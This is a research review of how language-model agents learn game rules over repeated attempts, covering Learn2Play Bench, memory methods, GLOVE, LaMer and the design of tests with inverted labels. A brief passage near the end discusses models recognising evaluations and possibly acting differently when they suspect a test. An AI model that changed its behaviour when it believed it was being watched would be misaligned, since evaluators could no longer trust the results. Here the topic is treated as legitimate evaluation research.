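Even after a designer renames every object and action, the story can still suggest how to behave. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving. The agent is a student tracing a disease outbreak in one game, an engineer fixing a computer fault in another, and a detective looking for a stolen diamond in the third.

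Each agent also had one of ten personalities, such as a careful reader or someone who prefers conversation. Across 1,890 sessions with three models, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Agents talked most in the outbreak, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mystery.

Replacing the action verbs with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" didn't weaken this pattern. In the outbreak, talking rose from 31% to 52% of GPT-4o's actions, and reading fell from 29% to 4%. Reading stayed at 59% in the computer game. Testing rose from 18% to 32% in the mystery, but with only seven sessions per game, that could be chance. Without meaningful action names, an agent may rely more on the words that remain.

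Wang and colleagues argue that these tendencies come from pretraining and are not sensible adaptations to the games. Their evidence is that more talking correlated with less success in the outbreak for two of the three models, as did more testing in the mystery. But an agent might talk more because it is already stuck. In the computer game, reading correlated with success for all three models, so the habit may have been useful there.

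The games aren't perfectly matched either. The computer game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, which could partly explain why its share of talking is low. The experiment also measures what agents do, not how they respond to feedback. An agent could start with a habit from the story and drop it as soon as the evidence counted against it, and an average over the whole session would largely hide the change.

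### Worlds with almost no words

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) also removes the story. Its agents have to identify a hidden finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. An agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string (a membership query), or propose a complete machine and ask whether it is correct (an equivalence query).

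Computer scientists have had a reliable method for this problem for decades. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes the classic version, L\*, which records the answers in a table and assigns strings to different states when their rows differ.

Imagine a box with a lamp, a red button and a blue button. The lamp starts on. The red button moves the box through three hidden settings in a circle, and the lamp is on only in the first. The blue button does nothing. Every query starts with the box in its first setting, and L* begins with these:

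| Buttons pressed | Lamp |
|---|---|
| None | On |
| Red | Off |
| Blue | On |
| Red, red | Off |
| Red, blue | Off |

All five answers fit a machine in which red turns the lamp off for good, so L* proposes that machine. The reply is a counterexample in which the lamp is on after three red presses. The lamp is off after one press and after two, but one more press lights it only in the second case. The algorithm therefore splits "off" into two settings and finds the right machine.

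*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* reports that language-model agents sometimes made nontrivial discoveries of this kind but were far less robust and efficient than the classic algorithms. The symbols have no meaning, so agents can't get the answer from ordinary associations. Software can also check a proposed machine exactly. But the test still requires careful bookkeeping, and an agent may fail because it loses track of earlier answers. Pretraining can also help, since a model may know L* from textbooks and try to carry it out.

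Equivalence queries also make the problem unlike most games, because they let the learner submit a theory and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. In a game, a player who wrongly believes that water heals normally has to think of the experiment that would expose the mistake.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to ordinary play. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few actions but no written instructions, so it has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Even without words, pretraining may lead the agent to expect that a shape which moves after every key press is the player, or that a barrier will block the player's way.

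*Tycho* (2026) approaches the games with programmatic world models, in which code represents how the game works, so its results depend on the harness as well as the model. If an agent does badly, it may have misread the grid, misunderstood the rules or never worked out the goal, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

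## Learning over repeated attempts when the rules defy expectation

A single episode may end before an agent has enough evidence to give up a false expectation. If the agent can play again and keep a record, it can use one attempt to find out how the world works and apply what it found in the next. Learn2Play Bench, released in October 2026, tests this with 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover.

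### Twenty games with unstated rules

Li and colleagues designed the games by hand so that models would not already know them from pretraining. At each step, the player reads a description and picks from a list of actions. The same actions in the same game always have the same results, and a program scores every episode.

SynergyCorp is the office game in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The player has 30 actions per episode to win over a series of bosses. The eight actions fall into four pairs, and each type of boss ranks the pairs differently. Items on a boss's desk reveal which actions will work, although some are decoys. Repeating an action makes it less effective.

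A model could guess some of the rules from ordinary life. In Roadside Observatory, the player should help a mechanic before asking for a ride. In Lost and Found, the player should inspect each lost item in private, so that impostors can't repeat details that only the owner would know. When the harness erased its memory after every episode, Claude Opus 5 still averaged 90% of the reference score in Lost and Found, but only 15% in SynergyCorp.

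Ten of the games are identical in every episode. In the other ten, visible details such as the bosses or the menu change, but the underlying rule stays the same. The five hardest games run for ten episodes and the other 15 for five. Each agent plays every game in three separate trials and carries nothing over between trials.

Learn2Play Bench tests agents where ordinary expectations mislead them. But it has no version of SynergyCorp in which hard work is rewarded or the actions have neutral names, so its scores show whether agents learn unexpected rules but not how much their expectations slow them down.

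### Four measures of a run

Li and colleagues express each score as a percentage of a reference score, which is the exact maximum in 14 games and a partly proved or estimated value in the other six. Suppose an agent scores 20, 10, 40, 60 and 50 in the five episodes of one trial.

- **Max** is the highest score, 60. With several trials, it is the average of each trial's highest score.
- **Mean** is the average over all episodes, 36.
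- **Learning Gain** is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few.
- **Learning Slope** is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores, which is 11 points per episode here.

For a game with T episodes, Learning Gain uses k episodes at each end, where k is half of T, rounded down, but never more than 3:

Learning Gain = (sum of last k scores − sum of first k scores) ÷ k

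With five episodes, k is 2, so the gain is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two, leaving out the middle episode. Those averages are 55 and 15, so the gain is 40.

Gain and slope can't be interpreted without the mean score. An agent that scores 90 five times has a gain of zero, whether it knew the rule beforehand or worked it out during the first episode. GPT-6 Astra averaged 98.4 in Lost and Found, leaving it almost no room to improve, and its gain was 3.9.

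For the overall results, each of the five hardest games counts three times, which gives them half of the total weight.

### Agents and people compared

Li and colleagues ran 11 models in the same coding agent, OpenCode, which lets a model run programs and save files. The table shows seven of the models and the human players.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
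| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | +3.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

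Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean in this harness, and Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain. Qwen's gain was only 2.2 points larger than Opus 5.5's, a difference that chance could easily produce with three trials per game. Opus 5.5's mean was 7.2 points higher than Opus 5's, about four times the standard error, so that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

Agents can evidently learn at least one counterintuitive game quickly. In SynergyCorp, Kimi K3 gained 47 points. It reached its best score in the fifth and last episode of every trial, and these scores averaged 92.

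Separate runs show that such gains depend on memory. When a simpler harness erased the record after every episode, the overall gain was +0.3 for Kimi K3, −0.1 for GPT-5 Mini and −5.1 for Opus 5. Agents that improved must have used something they kept from earlier episodes, though Kwon and colleagues' experiment with flipped rewards suggests that it need not have been the scores. In these games, the record also describes what each action did, and the agents may have learned from that.

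The human peak of 84.3 is not directly comparable with the agents' peaks. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and Li and colleagues used the result of the student with the highest peak. The human figure therefore combines the best results of different people, whereas each agent's figure averages three trials. Choosing the best of 25 agent runs would raise the agents' peaks too. The average student peaked at 43.6, below all 31 combinations of model and harness or memory method except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

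People and agents also seemed to explore differently. In the games that repeat exactly, Li and colleagues compared the three best human players of each game with Opus 5 under six memory methods. The similarity between one episode's actions and the next averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time and agents 22%. But the 33% figure comes from only 39 drops, and one of the six methods erases the agent's memory between episodes, so an agent may repeat its last attempt because it has forgotten it, not because it decided to play safe.

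Agents had an advantage where the work was laborious. In Model Auditor, the player tests an unknown machine and then predicts its outputs. In one trial, Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's hidden coefficients, then used algebra to check whether another set would fit equally well. It scored 100 in each of the last two episodes. The two best human players ran 75 and 57 tests over five episodes, but almost none in the last two.

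### Raw records or written lessons

Li and colleagues also held the model fixed and compared ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. They tested full records, Reflexion's short lessons, and EvoTest's rewritten prompt and program. They also tested ReasoningBank, which collects reusable lessons from successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful episodes only.

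| Method | Kimi K3: Max | Mean | Gain | Opus 5: Max | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
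| No memory | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

With Kimi K3, full records ranked first on all four measures, including slope, but tied with EvoTest on the mean. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule, while the full record keeps the evidence against it.

One example comes from GemForge, where the player combines materials into gems and gems into more valuable ones. In one EvoTest run with Opus 5, the agent combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. By the fifth episode, its prompt included an instruction never to try fusing higher-tier gems, which also ruled out pairs it had not tested. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of the last three episodes.

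One failure was very weak evidence for that rule. The game has five recipes for first-tier gems and four for turning those into second-tier gems. The five first-tier gems make ten different pairs, so if each of the four recipes combines two different gems, the other six pairs produce slag. Even a player who knew that recipes existed would expect the first guess to fail more often than not.

But agents can make this mistake without a summarising method. In an OpenCode run, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after a failed fusion, treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426. Li and colleagues also say that the EvoTest case doesn't prove that compression caused the overall difference between the methods.

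The advantage of full records depends on the model and the measure. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest peak and mean, and Reflexion beat full records on all four measures, some by tiny margins. With GPT-5 Mini, Reflexion had the highest peak, full records the highest mean and EvoTest the largest gain. Full records are also expensive because the harness resends them with every action. With Opus 5, they cost an estimated $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion.

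### The same model in a different harness

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both did better in OpenCode than with any of these memory methods. Li and colleagues explain that OpenCode lets the model decide when to review old feedback, run a calculation or check a plan, while the other methods follow fixed steps. GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode, with a mean of 22.3 compared with 28.9 to 37.3 under the memory methods, so weaker models may not make good use of this freedom.

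Two models did better still in the harnesses that their own developers had built:

| Model | Harness | Max | Mean | Learning Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |

Opus 5 in Claude Code had a higher mean than Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and a larger gain than Qwen 3.8 Max. The models that led the main comparison therefore led only within OpenCode. Claude Code also cost less, at $0.65 per episode compared with $2.57 for OpenCode.

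Li and colleagues attribute the difference to developers training their models on their own harnesses, but they didn't test this. If they are right, part of the improvement may come from familiar commands rather than better use of experience. Interface Reliance measures this kind of dependence on familiar commands.

### New details, same rule

An agent can improve at a repeating game by memorising a list of moves, unless the details change between episodes. To separate memorising from learning the rule, Li and colleagues made a control version, with identical episodes, of each of the ten games whose details change. The table shows Learning Slope over ten episodes.

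| Model and harness | Same details every time | Changing details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed, but its slope fell by more than half when the details changed, while Opus 5's slope fell only a little. The small differences, including the slight increases for Qwen and Codex, could easily be chance, since slopes in these games typically varied by one or two points from trial to trial.

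Game records from the tenth episode of SynergyCorp suggest what three models had learned. All three faced the same new bosses. Opus 5 read the items on each desk, applied what it had learned about them, and often chose an effective action straight away. It scored 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent an action testing each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tried actions on every boss again and scored 67.

In Poisoner, a cruder example, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the five episodes, although the menu changed and the king sometimes refused that dish. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and concluded that sourness didn't matter. When he accepted a dish that wasn't hot, it ruled out temperature and tested saltiness next.

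In both games, the slower agents had learned something that was true of earlier episodes but wrong to apply to later ones. When the environment changes, memory helps only if the agent stores why an action worked as well as which action it was.

### Knowing the rule but planning badly

In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to eight rooms without breaking three hidden taboos. For example, placing an actor next to a scholar haunts both rooms, and a guest with a lantern must not sleep in the room with a mirror. A haunting causes panic, which spreads through neighbouring occupied rooms until it reaches an empty one.

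In one trial, Opus 5 had written down both of these taboos correctly. It then put each guest in a room that was safe at the time, and when the last actor arrived, no safe room was left. In the next episode, it decided to reserve rooms for guests with few safe options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests were different, so the increase doesn't prove the new plan was better.

An agent can also score well without knowing everything about its environment. A good route was enough for Opus 5 in Claude Code to achieve the maximum score in Dungeon in all three trials, although none of its records contained a complete map of the 20 rooms.

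### When a learned rule stops being true

The rules in Learn2Play Bench stay fixed, whereas *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) studies agents whose own experience becomes misleading because the world changes after they have learned how it works.

One of their tests uses FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player crosses ice and avoids holes. The map has two destinations, one worth a full point and the other half a point. After the agent has built up a memory of the game, the two values swap but the map stays the same. The old route still avoids the holes, but it now leads to the destination worth half a point.

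GLOVE is an addition to the agent's memory system. After each action, it looks up what happened when the agent took the same action in the same state before. It treats the new result as a surprise if that result made up less than a set share, ε, of the past results:

past share of result s′ after action a in state s < ε

If an action has earned a full point in all ten past attempts, a result of half a point makes up none of the past results. When such surprises persist, GLOVE repeats the action, deletes the old records and stores the new results. If the action can't safely be repeated, GLOVE hides the old records and waits for the situation to come up again.

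The table shows scores out of 100 before and after the swap, averaged over four memory systems.

| Model | Before | After | Before, with GLOVE | After, with GLOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 35.6 | 68.1 | 33.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.4 | 96.2 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.8 | 46.9 | 85.0 | 47.5 |

With GPT-4o, the four memory systems scored between 50 and 57.5 after the swap without GLOVE, and between 92.5 and 97.5 with it. An agent that always reached the old destination would score exactly 50, so without GLOVE, GPT-4o seems to have mostly kept going there.

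The other rows show why a high score after a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the agent adapted. An agent that always walks to the same destination, whatever the reward, scores 50 in one phase and 100 in the other. Llama's score rose from 39 to 96, probably because it had settled on the half-point destination before the swap, and the swap made that choice correct.

Qwen3-30B had mostly found the better destination at first, and GLOVE barely helped it afterwards, probably because GLOVE corrects the record of what the agent does, not of what it avoids. Once GLOVE has corrected the value of the old favourite to half a point, memory lists two destinations at half a point each. In a case that Yin and Du describe, this tie led the agent to explore, but it may have given Qwen no reason to switch.

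The same problem appeared more clearly when Yin and Du moved the holes instead of the rewards. They compared GLOVE with simpler rules for updating memory, such as keeping only the latest result of each action. The first change to the map put a hole below a square on the agent's route, and the second removed it. With the latest-result rule, Qwen3-30B never stepped down again in 381 actions, so it never discovered that the way was clear, and it failed all 20 episodes. With GLOVE, which retests records that appear out of date, it succeeded in 15. When every method had the same total of 310 actions, GLOVE achieved 31 successes, compared with 18 for the best alternative.

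Neither FrozenLake test involves misleading wording, because the agent reads coordinates and past results. Yin and Du come closest with a shopping task in which the customer wants a "warm color". The correct answer changes from yellow to red, but the instructions stay the same. After the change, GPT-4o scored 87.5 with no memory and between 75 and 81.2 with the four ordinary memory systems, so outdated experience was worse than none. Adding GLOVE raised three of the four to between 93.8 and 98.8. Both colours are reasonable readings of "warm", so the task tests a shift in meaning rather than an inversion.

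### Training an agent to use its early attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning can discourage exploration, because it rewards each attempt separately. An attempt that fails but reveals where the danger lies earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, a training method that links up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection and starts again from the same position. Training then credits the first attempt with part of what later attempts earn:

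credit for the first attempt = r₁ + 0.6 r₂ + 0.36 r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of the three attempts, without the further discount within each attempt. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the first gets a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give it zero. Succeeding on the first attempt still earns more, so the model gains nothing by wasting that attempt when it can already solve the task.

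Jiang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B and compared LaMer with the best of four ordinary methods. Both used the same number of attempts per training step, but LaMer took about twice as long because it can't run linked attempts in parallel. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
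| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On the first attempt at MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than the method it was compared with, but by the third it did much better, as one would expect from an agent that uses early attempts to gather information. LaMer would have ranked below the other method on a benchmark that allowed only one attempt.

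The model also varied its actions more after LaMer than after ordinary training. But the untrained model varied its actions most, and without a special prompting method it solved only 13% of the Sokoban tasks and 9% of the MineSweeper tasks within three attempts. Variety alone therefore isn't enough, which is another reason to be cautious about treating people's more varied play in Learn2Play Bench as the cause of their high peaks.

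Unlike Kimi K3, the agents in LaMer did better with reflections than with full records. Agents trained with only their reflections solved 56.4% of the Sokoban tasks, compared with 34.8% for agents trained with only the full records, and they also did better in MineSweeper and WebShop. LaMer trains the model to write reflections by rewarding them according to the next attempt's result, whereas the methods in Learn2Play Bench use the model's summaries without training it to write them. Training may therefore make summaries more useful, though the tasks and models also differ.

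Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's advantage carried over to unfamiliar tasks. They trained agents on some household chores and tested them on others. LaMer raised success from 58% to 81% at cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36% to 50% at placing two objects. However, they didn't test LaMer under misleading wording. Three of its four environments hide part of the state, but objects still behave as their names suggest, so mines are always dangerous and fridges always cool things. An agent could learn to explore when it lacks information and still trust a misleading label.

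### Exploring before the task arrives

An agent can also explore without extra training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, let the agent investigate a website before anyone gives it a task. They call this dynamics grounding, and it has three stages:

1. A model invents ten users with different aims, such as someone who wants to see what happens when they search for a flight without choosing a date.
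2. An agent acts out each aim. After every action, a model compares the page before and after and writes a rule, such as "clicking Go opens a calendar".
3. A reasoning model removes trivial and repeated rules. The rest go into the prompt for every later task on that site.

On the 48 WebArena tasks that span several websites, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 2% to 23%, or from one task to about 11. The sample is small, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

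Exploring in advance avoids the problem faced by agents in *Semantic Bandits*, where every turn spent on a doubtful option could lower the score. It could therefore help in an inverted world, but Chen and colleagues tested it on websites and software tools that were unfamiliar, not deliberately misleading. The invented users are also based on a model's expectations about the site. If a button's name suggests that it is useless or dangerous, they may not include anyone with a reason to press it.

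Chen and colleagues also tested a lighter method that adjusts the model's output at each step towards the words in its current context. If the page has a button called "Go", the model becomes less likely to try "Search". This helps an agent use the right name, but not learn what the button does. In an inverted world, the agent would still have to press the button to find out.

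## Designing a test that isolates wording and visibility

Zhang and colleagues flipped the display in three AutoEnv worlds, but they never tested the same levels with both a full and a partial view. Austin and colleagues varied names and warnings, but a bandit problem has only one state, so they could hide only the rewards. A test that varied wording, visibility and warnings on the same levels would show how much each one matters. AutoEnv's three layers would make this test easy to build.

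### Twelve versions of every level

The designer writes one set of rules and generates, say, ten levels. One version of ObsEnv provides a full view and another a partial view. Three skins provide aligned, neutral and inverted wording, so a deadly square in the grid of grass and fire is labelled "fire", "dax" or "grass", respectively. Two instruction pages differ only in whether they include a warning. Each level has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions, all with the same safe route.

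The warning has to be true in every version, so it could read "Names in this game may not match what things do." "The names are swapped" would be false in the aligned version and would reveal the answer in the inverted one. The designer should also randomize which invented word marks the deadly squares in each episode, in case a model associates "dax" with danger more strongly than "blick".

Every version needs the same model, harness and step limit. A harness that drops old observations would hurt performance most when the view is partial, and this would look like an effect of visibility.

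### Effects as differences between averages

The table shows invented success rates for one agent.

| Wording | Full view | Partial view | Full view, warned | Partial view, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 70% | 85% | 65% |
| Neutral | 70% | 45% | 70% | 45% |
| Inverted | 50% | 15% | 70% | 30% |

If Y is the average score in a version, the effects are:

wording effect = Y(inverted) − Y(aligned)

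visibility effect = Y(partial) − Y(full)

interaction = visibility effect with inverted wording − visibility effect with aligned wording

Without a warning, the wording effect is −40 points with a full view and −55 with a partial one. The neutral row shows that half of the 40-point drop comes from removing the helpful words and half from replacing them with false ones. The visibility effect is −20 points with aligned wording and −35 with inverted wording, so the interaction is −15. Hiding part of the state lowers performance more here when the words are false, perhaps because an agent that sees less relies more on what it reads.

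The warning raises the full-view score by 20 points on inverted levels and lowers it by 5 on aligned levels. A designer who warned agents only on inverted levels would miss that drop. Comparing conditions that differ in more than one way can also hide an effect completely. Agents score 70% both on aligned levels with a partial view and on inverted levels with a full view and a warning, so someone who compared only those two conditions would conclude that inversion is harmless.

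Interactions are hard to interpret when scores are close to zero. If the agent scored 10% on the inverted full-view levels, hiding the state could lower its score by at most 10 points there, compared with 20 on the aligned levels. The interaction would then be positive, as if false words protected the agent from the effects of a partial view. The designer should choose levels that leave room for scores to fall.

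### Checks on the levels and the agent

A program that picks actions at random never reads the text, so its success rate should be the same in all twelve versions, apart from chance variation. If it isn't, a change the designer meant only for the display has altered the rules. The random program's success rate also shows how well an agent can score without understanding anything.

A solver that knows the rules shows the best possible result. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) includes one for MultiNet v2.0, a collection of mazes that the model sees as pictures. The mazes contain keys, doors, switches and gates, and the model has to discover how they work. The solver computes d, the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from any situation, which allows partial credit for a failed attempt:

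progress = 1 − d(end) ÷ d(start)

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and stops 10 actions from it scores 75%.

For the partial view, the designer needs another solver that knows the rules but sees only what the agent sees. If this solver succeeds 90% of the time on levels that the full-view solver always completes, then 10 percentage points of the visibility effect are unavoidable.

The designer should also test an agent that is told exactly which words are swapped. Suppose it scores 80% on the inverted full-view levels, where the uninformed agent scores 50%. Then 30 of the 40 points lost to inversion come from not being told about the swap, and the other 10 come from difficulty applying it.

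The MultiNet results would be easier to interpret with this control. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, but neither solved any of the 35 that contain a switch and gate. Because the models sometimes managed keys and doors, which require similar actions, the researchers conclude that they fail to discover what a switch does. Astra tried to pick up a switch 63 times, which fits this explanation.

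The researchers explained the mechanisms only in a preliminary experiment on 15 other mazes, where the models also received a text description of each state. Three models succeeded in 25 of 45 attempts with the explanation and 27 with the standard prompt, so the explanation didn't help there. If Astra still failed every switch maze after reading how switches work, its main problem would have to be something else, such as failing to notice what changed between two pictures.

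The designer should record when the agent first states the true rule and when it first acts on it. In one of the three AutoEnv worlds with a flipped display, the agent had to find a treasure. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out that the symbols for walls and paths were swapped, but it explored badly and never reached the treasure. Its score of zero doesn't distinguish it from an agent that never noticed the swap. Asking an agent about the rules might prompt it to reconsider them, so the designer should ask in a copy of the agent's context and keep the answer out of the real episode.

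### How precise thirty episodes are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate p over n independent attempts:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Ten levels with three runs each give 30 episodes per version, or 360 for all twelve. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error for one version is about 9 points. The difference between two versions has a standard error of about 13 points, because both averages are uncertain, and a 95% interval of about ±25 points. Narrowing that interval to ±10 points would take about 190 independent episodes per version. The interaction depends on four averages, so its interval is about ±36 points, and the invented interaction of −15 points could easily be due to chance.

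These figures assume that all 30 episodes are independent, but three runs on one level share its layout, and a hard layout tends to produce three failures. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs on the same level are no more alike than runs on different levels, and 1 if runs on the same level always agree. With m runs per level, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

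design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They ran each question 64 times, and ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The table applies these values to ten levels with three runs each.

| ρ | Equivalent independent episodes | 95% interval on a difference, separate sets of levels | Same levels, ideal case |
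|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | ±25 points | ±25 points |
| 0.30 | 19 | ±32 points | ±21 points |
| 0.77 | 12 | ±40 points | ±12 points |

The last column shows how much pairing can help, where pairing means using the same levels in both versions and averaging the difference on each level. A hard layout then lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out. The figures are based on the assumption that the change in wording lowers every level's chance of success equally. But a level with a clearly marked safe path could be the easiest with aligned wording and the most misleading with inverted wording, which would reduce or eliminate the gain from pairing.

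If the levels are not paired, more levels are better than more runs per level. Mustahsan and colleagues divide the variance of the average into two parts, for n levels with T runs each:

variance = σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (nT)

Here σ_b² is the variance between levels and σ_w² is the variance between runs on the same level. With 30 episodes in total, the σ_w² term is the same however the episodes are divided into levels and runs, but the σ_b² term is a third as large with 30 levels as with ten.

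Levels of the same world also resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such resemblance using sets of 100 maths problems. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to another when the problems came from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ten levels of the fire-and-grass grid can show that inversion hurts an agent in that grid, but showing that it hurts agents in general requires many worlds.

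Researchers also can't tell from a few worlds how much worlds differ. Qiu tried to estimate the uncertainty of coding scores by resampling the software repositories that the tasks came from. With only two repositories, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 53% of the time.

The standard formula is also unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent fails all 30 episodes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true success rate were certainly 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to 11% if the episodes are independent.

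### How quickly the agent changes its mind

A lower score with inverted wording may reflect a reasonable trust in labels, which are usually right. For example, sampling every bottle marked "poison" to check the label would not make an agent better.

People also trust what they are told. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* reports that accurate advice can greatly improve people's choices, while inaccurate advice often harms them. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* measured the effect of misleading advice using two pairs of options, each with one option rewarded 80% of the time and the other 30%. In the first ten trials, healthy participants chose the better option an average of 69% of the time in the pair they learned without advice and 48% in the pair that came with a misleading instruction.

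A more useful measure is how much evidence the agent needs before it acts on the true rule. In the earlier odds example, an ideal learner needed four observations to favour inversion. The designer doesn't know the agent's initial odds but can vary the strength of the evidence. If each observation were 16 times as probable under inversion, instead of four times, the same learner would need only two observations. An agent that needs four in both cases isn't giving the stronger evidence enough weight.

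The designer should count informative observations rather than steps. Forcing the first few actions gives every agent the same evidence, so the remaining differences come from how agents use evidence rather than how they look for it. Austin and colleagues did this with the first choice in one experiment.

### The source of a false statement

A false legend tests how an agent weighs its instructions against its observations, as well as what it expects words to mean. In the AutoEnv treasure world, where Zhang and colleagues swapped the symbols for walls and paths, the instructions still gave the ordinary meanings. An agent that kept to those meanings might have been slow to learn, or it might have given its instructions more weight than its own observations. The second explanation is a serious possibility because developers train models to follow instructions.

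To separate the effect of wording from that of authority, the designer can remove the legend so that only the ordinary meanings of "fire" and "grass" mislead the agent. Another version can attribute the same false statement to different sources, such as the instruction page, a sign on the wall or a stranger in the game. If the agent gives up the stranger's claim after one bad result but keeps following the instruction page through ten, the difference comes from the source's authority.

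The test also needs to control for position in the prompt. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that agents used documentation much more when it was attached to the task message than in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

### Agents that recognise the trick

A warning, or a world where fire is obviously everywhere, may lead the agent to suspect a trick before it has any evidence. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) raises the broader concern that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

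The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, the visible reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single reply and in 6% of those where it acted and saw the results. The researchers found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. Yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most artificial.

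The aligned versions partly protect against this problem. In the cabin, a program that always does the opposite of what the labels suggest escapes every time with inverted labels but dies every time with aligned ones, so only an agent that checks the labels can do well at both. The designer can also swap some pairs of words and leave others alone, so that finding one swap doesn't reveal the rest.

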